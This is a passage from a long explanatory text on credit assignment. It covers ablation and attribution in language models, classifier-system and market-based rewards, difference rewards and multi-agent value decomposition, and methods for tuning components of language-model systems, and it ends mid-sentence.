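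In the basic experiment, a researcher runs the model on a prompt and records the logit of the answer, then does the same with one part's output changed. Researchers call this change an ablation. They call the resulting difference in the logit the part's total effect because it includes everything the change causes in later layers. The total effect is a leave-one-out score, with the logit in place of the system score.

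### Zero, the average or another input

The result depends on what she replaces the part's output with. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement, 4 on a false statement with almost the same wording, and 5 on average over many statements. She could replace the 6 with any of three values.

| New activity | Question |
|---|---|
| 0 | What happens if the neuron adds nothing? |
| 5, its average | What does the neuron add by departing from its usual activity? |
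| 4, its value on the false statement | How much does its response to the difference between the statements matter? |

Setting the activity to zero looks most like deleting an agent, but it also removes the constant amount that the neuron adds to every statement. It moves the neuron three times as far as swapping in the false statement's value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such changes on one scale:

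*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ.

Here *v* is the new activity, *m* is halfway between the activities on the two statements, and Δ is the other statement's activity minus this one's. A dose *λ* of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about truth, and −1 gives it the other statement's activity. In the example, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −5 on the true statement, which reverses the neuron's signal, and +5 on the false one, which strengthens it.

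The average is a dose of 0 here only because it happens to lie halfway between the two activities. Using the value from a random input avoids activities that the part never has, but the result then depends on which input the researcher draws, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 other prompts. Even then, combining one part's activity from one prompt with everything else from another may create a state that no input would produce.

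### Direct attribution and gradients

Ablating every part separately takes at least one run per part. Direct attribution needs only one run in total. The final vector is the sum of everything that the parts wrote to it, and each logit is close to a weighted sum of the vector's entries, provided that a final rescaling step stays fixed. So

direct effect of part *i* = *w* · *c*(*i*),

where *c*(*i*) is the vector that the part wrote, *w* contains the weights for the answer token, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Apart from a constant, the direct effects add up to the logit.

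Measuring a part's direct effect on the output doesn't show what would happen without that part, and it gives no credit to a part that only supplies other parts. Counting the bricks in Lewontin's wall has the same limits. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects, even though those layers had almost no direct effect, because later layers depend on their output.

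Gradient methods estimate the total effect instead. The gradient is the rate at which the logit changes when a part's activity changes slightly, including the consequences in later layers. One backward calculation, of the kind used in training, gives this rate for every part. The estimate is then

gradient × (new activity − old activity).

If the logit rises by 0.5 for each unit of the neuron's activity, changing the activity from 6 to 4 should lower the logit by 1. This assumes the rate stays the same between those two values, which is often false for large changes. Some methods therefore average the gradient at several points between the old and new values, which takes more computation.

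### Testing many parts together

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the Shapley value to the units of a network to account for what units do in combination. They sampled combinations and used an algorithm that finds the highest-scoring units without estimating every score precisely. Removing the 30 top-scoring filters (units that each detect one pattern anywhere in an image) effectively destroyed the accuracy of the image classifier Inception-v3. This shows that the set was essential, but not that credit was divided correctly within it. They also used the scores to find filters responsible for biased face recognition, and removed them as a quick repair.

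*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) took a second approach, treating credit as a prediction problem. Its method, COAR, ablates random sets of parts, records the network's output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which parts were left intact. Each part's weight in the linear model is its credit for that output.

The running example shows how close the two approaches are. A linear model fitted to all eight coalitions, with equal weight on each, starts at −7.5 and adds 7.5 for the planner, 57.5 for the solver and 7.5 for the checker. The three added amounts are the Banzhaf values, and KernelSHAP's weighting would give the Shapley values instead. The model predicts 65 for the full system, which scores 70, and 50 for the solver alone, which scores 40. These errors come from interactions between the components, so testing more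 coalitions doesn't remove them. An advantage of the approach is that the researcher can measure such errors on coalitions she hasn't used in the fit.

Both approaches led to practical uses. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) used Shapley values in software testing to find the neurons most responsible for changed predictions. The work on COAR used its credits to edit models' behavior without further training. Much of the later research on language models looks instead for circuits, small sets of parts that together produce one behavior, and usually relies on ablating parts to find them.

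### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time and measured the logit of the model's top answer. They expected the logit to fall by at least the layer's direct effect, since later layers would also lose information they use, but for most layers and prompts it fell by less.

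To find out why, they compared the direct effects of all the later layers before and after each ablation. When they ablated the attention block in layer 18, for example, the one in layer 20 added more to the answer's logit. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less when the attention block supporting that answer was ablated.

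In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. A layer that normally adds 1 to the logit would therefore seem to add only about 0.3 in an ablation test. The compensation was most regular at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92 per cent of its variation. The developers had trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair.

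The 0.3 figure correctly measures the loss from ablating the layer, but it understates what the layer contributed in the normal run. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that did the work or to the parts that would have replaced it. The two identical solvers raise the same problem, except that nobody deliberately put duplicates in the network.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested whether the effect also occurs for single attention heads and ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the later parts overcompensated, so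 the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair came from the rescaling step before the output, which divides the vector by its size. Ablating a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the same step then enlarges everything that remains. If *r* is the size before the ablation divided by the size after it,

change in logit = (*r* − 1) × original logit + *r* × change in direct effect.

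Suppose the original logit is 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. If the vector shrinks so that *r* is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half the loss, even though no other part has taken over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but they treat this figure as rough. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which can change the vector's size most, or holding the scale fixed.

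Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports it in models that make predictions from tables of data, where performance fell right after an ablated layer and recovered in later layers. In one of these models, TabPFN(2.5), performance typically did not recover when an early layer was ablated.

### Backups and counterweights

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The circuit helps the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Ablating all three lowered the margin between the two names' logits only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, rose from 0.57 to 1.68.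 Ablating the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant parts that the ablation activates. Ahmad and colleagues think nothing needs to switch on. In their account, a later part responds in proportion to the earlier signal all the time, including in normal runs:

contribution = *a* + *γλ*,

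where *λ* is the dose given to the earlier part. If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is −1.5, the later part lowers the right answer's score by 1 in a normal run, when *λ* is 1. Once the earlier signal is gone and *λ* is 0, the later part raises that score by 0.5. This looks like a backup starting work, but the same rule applied throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call parts with a negative *γ* counterweights.

They tested this on four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, replacing the activity of one or two neurons with their activity from the opposite statement removed more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

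The difference affects how much credit a part deserves. A dormant backup contributes nothing until something fails, whereas a counterweight may lower the right answer's score in every normal run. Ahmad and colleagues present their rule as a single explanation for self-repair, while Rushing and Nanda doubted that there was one. But the new evidence comes mainly from one task with one-word answers, and from parts chosen because they write words related to truth or falsity. This evidence is too narrow to rule out other mechanisms in ordinary text.

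In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that during ordinary runs in five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous one had just written, especially in the first two-thirds of the stack. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers strengthened a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more. Direct attribution can therefore credit a layer for something that the next layer removes.

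### Predicting the effect of an intervention

An attribution method is a useful substitute for intervention only if its scores predict the effects of interventions. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) tested a method that traces credit backward through a single run. The method holds fixed how strongly each head attended to each token and how active each neuron was, so the remaining calculation consists of sums. They used it to score how strongly each part influences later ones.

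The researchers then cut the connection from a part to all later attention blocks, or to all later MLP blocks, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. In five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer between a part's score and the drop in prediction quality was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. These results are strong, but the researchers tested only five parts per layer and chose them to cover the whole range of scores, which makes them easier to rank than parts with similar scores. They also cut only one type of connection at a time, so the results don't show that the scores predict the effect of removing a part completely.

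On the sentences about Mary and John, the method recovered three connections that earlier researchers had established by intervention. It also gave high credit to parts in the lowest layer. To check these, Chen and colleagues used similar sentences that didn't repeat a name. The parts known to matter for the task mostly lost credit, while those in the lowest layer kept theirs, so their credit had little to do with the task. This check requires matched sentences, and some tasks have no suitable match.

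Predictions can also fail when more than one part changes. Gong and colleagues tested whether scores from normal runs could identify the eight backup heads among 141 candidates. They measured success by the chance that a backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Three gradient methods scored between 0.58 and 0.67, and ablating each head separately scored 0.60. The researchers then ablated each head with the three main heads in place and again without them. Ranking the heads by how much their effect grew scored 0.94. This increase is the sum of all the interaction terms that link a head to the three main ones.

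This method works only if the researcher already knows which main parts to remove. Its rankings were also much less accurate in a broader test on 12 sets of heads, where their average correlation with measured repair was 0.12. The gradient itself did not cause the gradient methods to fail on the backups. When Gong and colleagues calculated the best of these methods before and after removing the main heads and used the difference, its score rose from 0.67 to 0.94.

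## Should each part learn from the system's reward or from its own?

The designer of a learning system can reward every part with the whole system's score or give each part its own reward. Separate rewards require a rule for dividing credit while the parts are still changing. The bucket brigade in Holland's classifier systems was an early attempt at such a rule.

### Payment along a chain of rules

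In a classifier system, each rule posts a message when its condition holds, and the message can trigger other rules. In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, Holland (1985) compares the rules to middlemen in an economy. Each rule has a strength, which works like a bank balance. Rules that could act bid a fraction of their strength, and the highest bidders win. Each winner pays its bid to the rules that triggered it, and the rules that are active when a reward arrives share it.

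Suppose rule A triggers B, B triggers C, and C's action earns a reward of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its current strength.

| After run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| many | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The reward moves back one step per run, so Holland estimated that it takes about *n* runs to reach a rule *n* steps before the payoff. He thought general rules could shorten the delay. A "going home" rule, for instance, stays active for the whole journey. It receives a reward on arrival, and on the next trip it passes credit to the rule that started the journey.

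In the last row, every rule pays 50 and receives 50. The three bids add up to 150 although the reward is only 50, because each bid has become an estimate of the reward that follows the rule, not a share of it. Later designers made estimating this reward an explicit aim. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) describes a 1994 system by Stewart Wilson that moved each rule's strength towards the reward received plus a discounted part of the next rules' strength. Temporal-difference learning uses the same update, learning from the gap between successive predictions of reward.

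### Parasites and whole rule sets

Holland also considered a parasite, a rule that triggers C without doing the work C depends on. If C then can't act, the parasite pays its bid and receives nothing, so it loses strength until it can no longer compete. But he set aside the case where a parasite is active at the same time as the useful rule. In the simplest version of his scheme, the two rules then split C's payment equally. A parasite alongside B would take 25 of C's 50, and B's strength would settle at 250 instead of 500. B would then bid only 25, and a rival rule leading to a reward of 30 could outbid it.

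According to Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*, this problem proved hard to solve. Buyers in a real economy can decide whom to pay, but a rule in a classifier system is too simple to identify which of its suppliers contributed.

The researchers who scored whole sets of rules became known as the Pittsburgh school, and Holland's approach as the Michigan style. Demski compares the Michigan style to a company that promotes good employees and fires bad ones, and the Pittsburgh style to customers choosing between companies. Under the Pittsburgh approach, a useless rule may survive in a good set, but it can't take credit from the rules around it. However, a good rule in a bad set disappears with the set. The system also can't adjust single rules during a trial, because it has no score until the trial ends.

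Neither school clearly won. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) argued that methods which score whole programs stop making progress on most complex problems, but they judged that classifier systems had never achieved their goal either. Bull reports that interest in Holland's design faded, then revived after 1995, when Wilson began to rate rules by how accurately they predicted their reward instead of by how much reward they received.

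Baum's answer was an artificial economy called Hayek. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes a version in which the agent that bids highest owns the world for one step. That agent pays the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward plus the next owner's payment. Only one agent owns the world at a time, so a parasite can't split a payment with a useful agent.

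*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied this scheme to language-model agents. All the agents run on the same unchanged model, and each has a prompt that says when to act and what to do. Agents also pay a periodic rent. Bankrupt agents are replaced, and wealthy ones produce variants of themselves. Each new agent's bid is set just above the highest rival bid, so the agent gets at least one chance to act.

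On MATH, a set of competition problems, a population of agents running on Llama-3.1-8B scored 15.9 per cent before training. After training, the best run scored 57.0 per cent, above the 51.9 per cent officially reported for the model working alone. But the runs averaged 43.9 per cent, so the market did not reliably beat a single agent on MATH. That average was still a large improvement for agents limited to short outputs. On research-level science questions, the population averaged 8.5 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for a rival method of evolving agents.

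An agent can still profit in this market by writing something useless. If what it writes happens to trigger an agent with a higher bid, it receives more than it paid. Rent and competition from new agents make this harder but don't rule it out.

### What backpropagation solved

Demski regards backpropagation, the backward calculation that gives a network's gradients, as the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do. The bucket brigade passes the next rule's bid back to the rule before it. Backpropagation instead tells each part how fast the result would change if its output changed. Suppose one part of a network outputs 2, the next part triples it to 6, and the right answer is 10. Raising the first output by 0.1 would raise the result by 0.3, a rate of 3. Since the result is too low, the first part should raise its output, and the rate gives the size of the effect. A part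 whose output has no effect on the result gets a rate of zero, however often it is active.

Backpropagation requires a known, smooth function at every step. It works inside a planner or a solver, but not across a typical boundary between them, because the planner passes on words, which can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A database or a customer further along the chain has no formula to differentiate. A designer can still train each model with backpropagation, but needs some other way to turn the system's result into a signal for that model.

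### Why learning to act needs an assumption

Demski argues that this difficulty is general. A system that learns to predict receives the right answer afterwards, which shows which prediction was wrong and how to correct it. But a system that learns to act receives only the reward for what it did. That reward doesn't identify which actions earned it, or what the system would have received if it had acted differently. He concludes that learning to act requires either a model that fills in the missing information or an assumption about how rewards relate to actions.

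A common assumption is that experience comes in separate episodes, such as games of chess, and that each reward depends only on actions in the same episode. Another assumption, called ergodicity, is that the environment keeps returning to the same situations, so the learner can compare the results of different actions in them. Actor-critic methods instead train a second part, the critic, to predict future reward. If the prediction rises after an action, the action was probably good. Researchers usually call these methods model-free because they don't predict the whole environment, but Demski points out that the critic is still a model of the part that matters.

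The best candidate for a counterexample is the policy gradient, a method that credits a reward to every action that came before it, whether or not the action contributed. Much of this credit is undeserved, but over enough repetitions the errors cancel and the useful actions get more credit than the others. Demski replies that the errors cancel only if similar situations recur often enough, which is the ergodicity assumption again. He grants that evolution learns without a model, since it selects directly for reproductive success, but an animal can't use that signal to learn during its own life.

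He calls the later part of this argument conjectural, and the argument doesn't rule out other methods. The assumptions are also often easy to satisfy. A coding task has a start, an end and a test, so it is reasonable to treat it as an episode. That is much less safe for a customer-service system, where a rude answer today may lose the company a sale next year.

### A shared reward or a local one

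A great advantage of giving every part the system's reward is that a part can raise its own reward only by raising the system's. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call any set of rewards with this property "factored", meaning that when only one part changes its action, its reward rises if and only if the system's does.

The disadvantage of learning from the system's reward is noise. Suppose every part of a system chooses at random between an action that adds 1 point to the system's reward and one that subtracts 1. A part with one partner needs to try each action 8 times to estimate the 2-point difference between them with a standard error of half a point. A part with 100 partners needs to try each action 800 times, because the other parts' choices cause most of the variation in the reward.

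A local reward, based on what the part itself does, removes much of this noise but may not be factored. Wolpert and colleagues showed the problem with a version of a puzzle about a crowded bar. Each week, 168 agents choose one of seven nights to go out. If *x* agents choose the same night, that night is worth

*x* × e^(−*x*/6),

which is highest when *x* is 6. The system's reward is the sum over the seven nights. There are far too many agents for seven good nights, so the best arrangement puts 6 agents on each of six nights and crowds the other 132 into the seventh, where they enjoy almost nothing.

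A natural local reward divides each night's value equally among those who attend. An agent on the crowded night then gets almost 0. It would get 0.31 on a night that 6 others attend, so it moves there, but that night's total value falls from 2.21 to 2.18. Other agents have the same reason to move, and they end up spread evenly at about 24 a night, which overcrowds every night. In the experiment, performance under this reward was poor and got worse over time, even though the local rewards added up exactly to the system's reward.

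### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer's solution was to reward each part with the difference it makes. If *G* is the system's reward and *z* lists the actions of all the parts, the difference reward is

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z* with *i*'s action replaced by a default).

To see why this is factored, suppose part *i* changes its action from *a* to *b* while the others keep theirs. The term being subtracted contains the default, not *i*'s real action, so it stays the same and cancels:

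*D*ᵢ(*b*) − *D*ᵢ(*a*) = *G*(*b*, others) − *G*(*a*, others).

Any change that raises *D*ᵢ therefore raises *G* by the same amount. In the running example, if the default is to leave the planner out, the planner's difference reward is its leave-one-out score, 10. If training improves the planner so that the system scores 73, this reward rises to 13. Using a cheaper planner as the default would change the 10 but not the increase of 3.

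Subtraction also removes noise, because the others' actions affect both terms. In the bar problem, the default is staying home. An agent on the crowded night gets about 0 and would get 2.18 − 2.21 = −0.03 if it joined 6 others on another night, so it has no reason to move. When all nights counted equally, agents took about 6,500 weeks to reach the best arrangement with the shared reward, and reached it more than 30 times faster with this one. When only one night counted, they were about 5 times faster. With this reward, an agent needed to know only how many people attended on its own night.

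The choice of default affects the noise. Tumer and Wolpert show in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that every default gives a factored reward, but that subtracting the average of *G* over the part's possible actions usually gives a clearer signal. They tested this on 100 faulty measuring devices, with one agent per device deciding whether to include it in a combined reading. Agents whose reward subtracted this average got the most accurate readings, while those that shared the system's reward had difficulty learning.

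The guarantee for difference rewards holds only when one part changes at a time. If a system has two identical solvers, either can get worse without losing any reward, but the system fails if both do. Difference rewards also can't lead a team to an improvement that requires two parts to change together.

### COMA

Calculating a difference reward requires the value of *G* in a situation that didn't happen. In the bar problem this takes one subtraction, but in most tasks it takes a simulator and a separate simulation for each part. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called COMA that uses a critic instead. During training, the critic takes the whole situation and every agent's action as input and learns to predict the team's future reward *Q*. The agents observe only their own surroundings, and they act without the critic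 once training ends.

COMA also avoids having to choose a default. It compares the agent's action with the average over everything the agent might have done, weighted by how likely it was to do each and with the others' actions held fixed:

advantage = *Q*(actual actions) − the sum, over *i*'s possible actions *u*, of *p*(*u*) × *Q*(*u*, others' actions).

Suppose an agent attacks with probability 0.75 and retreats with probability 0.25, and the critic predicts a reward of 12 if it attacks and 4 if it retreats. The probability-weighted average, called the counterfactual baseline, is 10. Attacking has an advantage of 12 − 10 = +2 and retreating has an advantage of 4 − 10 = −6, so training makes attacks more likely.

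Subtracting the baseline reduces noise without biasing learning. The baseline is the same whichever action the agent takes, and the probabilities of those actions always add up to 1. Any push to make one action more likely is matched by a push to make the others less likely, so subtracting the same number for every action doesn't change the average update.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. The table shows average win rates in per cent. The left column gives the better of two methods in which each agent learns independently, and the middle column gives results for a central critic with an ordinary baseline.

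| Battle | Independent | Central critic | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points in each of the four battles, though the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in all but the one with wraiths. In three of the battles, moving to a central critic helped more than the baseline did. The baseline is only as accurate as the critic's predictions about actions the agent didn't take, and those predictions can't be tested in the same battle.

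### Sums and monotonic combinations

Another family of methods learns a separate value for each agent's actions and requires these values to combine into a prediction of the team's reward. Each agent can then choose its highest-valued action. This works if those choices together are also the best joint choice, a property called individual-global-max.

VDN (value-decomposition networks) assumes that the team's value is the sum of the agents' values. QMIX assumes only that the team's value is a monotonic function of them, meaning that it never falls when one agent's value rises. Either assumption guarantees individual-global-max if it holds for the task. If each component in the running example chooses whether to join or stay out, no sum fits the table because the components interact, but a monotonic function can fit it because joining never lowers the score.

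*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives a small game that neither form can represent. Two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time, and both receive the amount in the table.

| | Second agent: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint choice is for both agents to choose A. But if the agents explore at random, choosing A earns (8 − 12 − 12) / 3 = −5.3 on average, while B and C each earn −4. In a sum, A has the same value whatever the other agent does, so the sum that best fits the table ranks A last. In the experiment, VDN's agents chose C and B, which earn 0.

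QMIX fails for a related reason. When the second agent chooses A, the reward is 8 if the first chooses A and −12 if it chooses B. When the second chooses B, the reward is −12 if the first chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. Under a monotonic function, A must be at least as good as B for the first agent in both cases, or no better in both, so no choice of values can fit these rewards. QMIX learned a value of about −8, the average reward, for all five outcomes that include A, and its agents chose B and C.

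Son and colleagues' method, QTRAN, learns the true table separately and uses a sum only to find the best action. The sum must equal the true value at the best joint choice and be no lower than the true value anywhere else. In the game, QTRAN gave A a value of 3.84 for the first agent and 4.16 for the second, which add up to 8, and both agents chose A. But the sum for A and B was 6.13, when the true value is −12. The agents can use QTRAN's values to choose their actions, but the values don't measure what each agent contributes.

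The same weakness affected VDN and QMIX in a hunting game that gave a reward when two predators caught the prey together and a penalty when one caught it alone. With four predators and a large penalty, the agents learned to run away from the prey. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that QTRAN's proofs show only that its solutions have the individual-global-max property, though some readers take them to show that it can represent every task with that property. Newer methods often outperform QTRAN.

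A difference reward wouldn't help agents that had both already settled on B. If either switched to A alone, the team's reward would fall from 0 to −12, and that agent's difference reward would also fall by 12. With any of these methods, the agents have to try A together, by chance or by plan, before they can learn that it is better.

### Fair shares in training

Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) combine shared and individual rewards in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*. They divide half the team's reward equally and the other half by Shapley value, as a company might combine a basic salary with a bonus. In the running example, the planner and the checker would get 15 points each and the solver 40. The equal share is meant to protect an agent whose contribution is underestimated, which may otherwise go unrewarded for so long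 that it stops learning well. They report better results than earlier methods in three sets of simulated tasks, especially in robot tasks that need close coordination.

The paper also claims to prove that the division is stable, meaning that no group of agents could earn more by leaving, provided that agents never add less to a larger group than to a smaller one. This can't be true as stated. If one agent earns 10 alone and the other adds nothing to any group, the condition holds, but the first agent receives 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 and would do better to leave. The error may not matter for training, since the agents can't leave, but it raises the question of why a training signal should have the properties of a fair division.

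### Holmström's theorem

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström considered people who produce something together when an outsider can observe their output but not how hard each person works. Each bears the burden of their own effort. He proved that if a rule always divides exactly the whole output among them, based on that output alone, efficient effort cannot be an equilibrium, because at least one person would gain by changing only their own effort.

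For example, suppose two partners each add 1 to the output with every unit of effort, and each personally loses *e*²/2 by putting in *e* units. Their joint gain is largest when both put in 1 unit, which produces 2 and loses them 1 in total, for a gain of 1. If they split the output equally, each keeps only half of what an extra unit of effort adds, so each stops at half a unit. They then produce 1 and lose 0.25 in total, so their joint gain falls to 0.75.

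Changing the split doesn't help. Each partner will choose the efficient effort only if they receive the full value of any small increase in output. Two partners would then receive 2 for every extra 1 they produce, but there is only 1 to share. This argument assumes that payments vary smoothly with output, but Holmström's proof also covers rules where they don't. His remedy was to let total payments differ from output. An outsider could promise the partners the whole output if it reaches 2 and keep everything if it falls short. If one partner puts in a full unit of effort, the other then gains by doing the same.

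The theorem doesn't apply to parts trained on a common reward. A planner gains nothing by making less effort, and training adjusts it to raise whatever number the designer supplies. The designer can also give the full 70 points to each of the planner, the solver and the checker, for a total of 210, because the rewards don't have to add up to the system's score. Difference rewards don't have to add up to it either. Each part receives the full value of any improvement it makes alone, which Holmström's partners could not all receive.

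The conflict returns if a designer divides the score among the parts and subtracts each part's own costs from its share. Suppose the checker adds 10 points to the score but uses computing time worth 5 points. If it receives a third of the score, checking adds 3.3 points to its reward and subtracts 5, so training would teach it to stop. If every part instead receives the system's score minus the whole system's costs, checking raises the checker's reward by 5 points, so it continues.

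The theorem also applies when different companies supply the components, pay their own costs and can hide how much work they do. A contract that only divides the system's revenue among them gives each too little reason to improve its component.

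## How do engineers decide which component of a language-model system to improve?

Improving the weakest component of a system can make the whole system worse. Suppose three models answer ten questions by majority vote. One gets questions 1 and 2 wrong, another gets 3 and 4 wrong, and the third gets 5, 6 and 7 wrong. No two fail on the same question, so the majority is right every time. If an engineer replaces the third model with a better one that fails only on questions 1 and 2, the majority gets both wrong and the system's score falls from ten to eight.

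D. Sculley and colleagues at Google wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), before today's language models existed, that in machine-learning systems "changing anything changes everything". For instance, one component may have learned to correct another's usual mistakes. If an engineer then fixes those mistakes, the first component will go on making corrections that are no longer needed.

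In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues proposed a way to find out which repairs would help before building them. They studied a system that captioned photographs. One component detected what was in the picture, a second composed candidate sentences, and a third ranked them. Online workers corrected one component's output, for example by removing an object that wasn't in the picture, and the rest of the system ran on the corrected version. The improvement in the final captions showed how much repairing that component could help.

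Correcting a component's output by hand and rescoring the system measures the component's room for improvement, not its current contribution. In the running example, the planner and the checker have the same Shapley value. But suppose that correcting every plan raises the system's score from 70 to 73, while correcting every verdict of the checker raises it to 85. The checker is then the better one to improve. The method takes a lot of human labour, and the hand corrections may be better than anything engineers can get the component to produce.

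Trying to improve the parts of a language-model system can also make the system worse. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) tested two automatic prompt-rewriting tools, DSPy and TextGrad, on five systems. On HotpotQA questions, TextGrad lowered the system's F1 score from 33.8 to 24.9, while DSPy raised it to 44.9. DSPy lowered the accuracy of a shopping recommender from 21.2 to 18.2 per cent, although this drop is less certain because the untuned recommender's results had a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

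The safest way to test a change is to run the whole system with it, but the number of runs grows quickly. If each of three components has nine candidate prompts, there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations, and trying each on 100 questions takes 72,900 runs. Researchers have therefore looked for signals they can use to rate one component at a time.

### A learned reward for each component

Wu and colleagues' method, also called Optimas, trains a model to predict which of a component's outputs will lead to the best system score. To get a training example for the planner, it would run the system on a question as far as the planner and sample two plans. The solver and the checker would then finish the job several times from each plan. If the first plan led to a correct answer in 7 of 10 attempts and the second in 4 of 10, the first would count as better. The reward model learns to give the better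 output a higher reward *r* by minimizing

loss = −log *σ*(*r*(better) − *r*(worse)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The loss is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the better plan's reward is 2 higher, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower.

In each round, Optimas picks a component at random and changes it to raise its local reward. It can rank candidate prompts by their average reward, train a model's weights, or choose among models and settings. It keeps the change only if the whole system's score rises on a small validation set. It then collects new comparisons and updates the reward models, because a new solver, for example, may need a different kind of plan.

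The learned rewards are meant to work like a difference reward, which rises only when the system's reward does, but how well they match the system's reward depends on the accuracy of a prediction. On pairs of outputs from the validation sets, they scored the better output higher 78 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 65 per cent for medical questions to 91 per cent for coding. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, did no better than chance, picking the better output 49.5 per cent of the time.

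A learned reward also picks up the biases of the system's score. F1 penalizes extra words, so on HotpotQA the reward model learned to give short answers higher rewards, and the tuned prompt included an instruction to keep the component's output short. This helps only if users also want short answers.

The table compares Optimas with the untuned system and with the best result from any other tuning method. The measures differ between systems, but all run from 0 to 100.

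| System | Untuned | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping recommendations | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Coding | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.92 per cent over the best baseline, but for two systems this figure leaves out the strongest alternative. In shopping this was REINFORCE, which trains on the system's own reward, and in coding it was leaving the system untuned. Including these alternatives lowers the average to about 10.6 per cent, still a substantial gain.

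Optimas used about 710 runs of the whole system on average, compared with 790 for DSPy and 800 for TextGrad, but training its reward models takes further computation. On the shopping system, REINFORCE needed more than three times as much data as Optimas and scored 2.4 points lower, which suggests that the learned reward was an efficient substitute for the system's score.

Wu and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that their method reaches a point where no change to a single component would help. Changing two components together may still improve the system, as in the QTRAN game, where both agents had to switch to A.

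### Criticism instead of gradients

Backpropagation can't pass through the text that agents exchange, so TextGrad uses written criticism in place of gradients. A language model criticizes the system's output, and TextGrad uses the criticism to revise the prompts. Unlike a gradient, the criticism doesn't measure how much the score would change if a prompt were revised, and the model may criticize a prompt that had no effect on the result.

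In Wu and colleagues' tests, TextGrad lowered the scores of four systems and raised the score of a fifth by 0.6 points. Only the drop on HotpotQA was much larger than the variation between runs. Wu and colleagues developed a competing method and may have tuned it more carefully than TextGrad.

### Comparing several runs of one question

*CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) uses a language model to compare completed runs. It starts with nine candidate prompts for each agent and combines them into nine complete systems, each using one candidate per agent, instead of trying every combination. All nine systems answer the same question. The method then divides the runs into random groups of three and shows each group to a judge model, with each agent's output and each run's score.

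The judge gives every agent in every run a credit between −1 and 1. Averaging over all the questions gives each prompt a single number:

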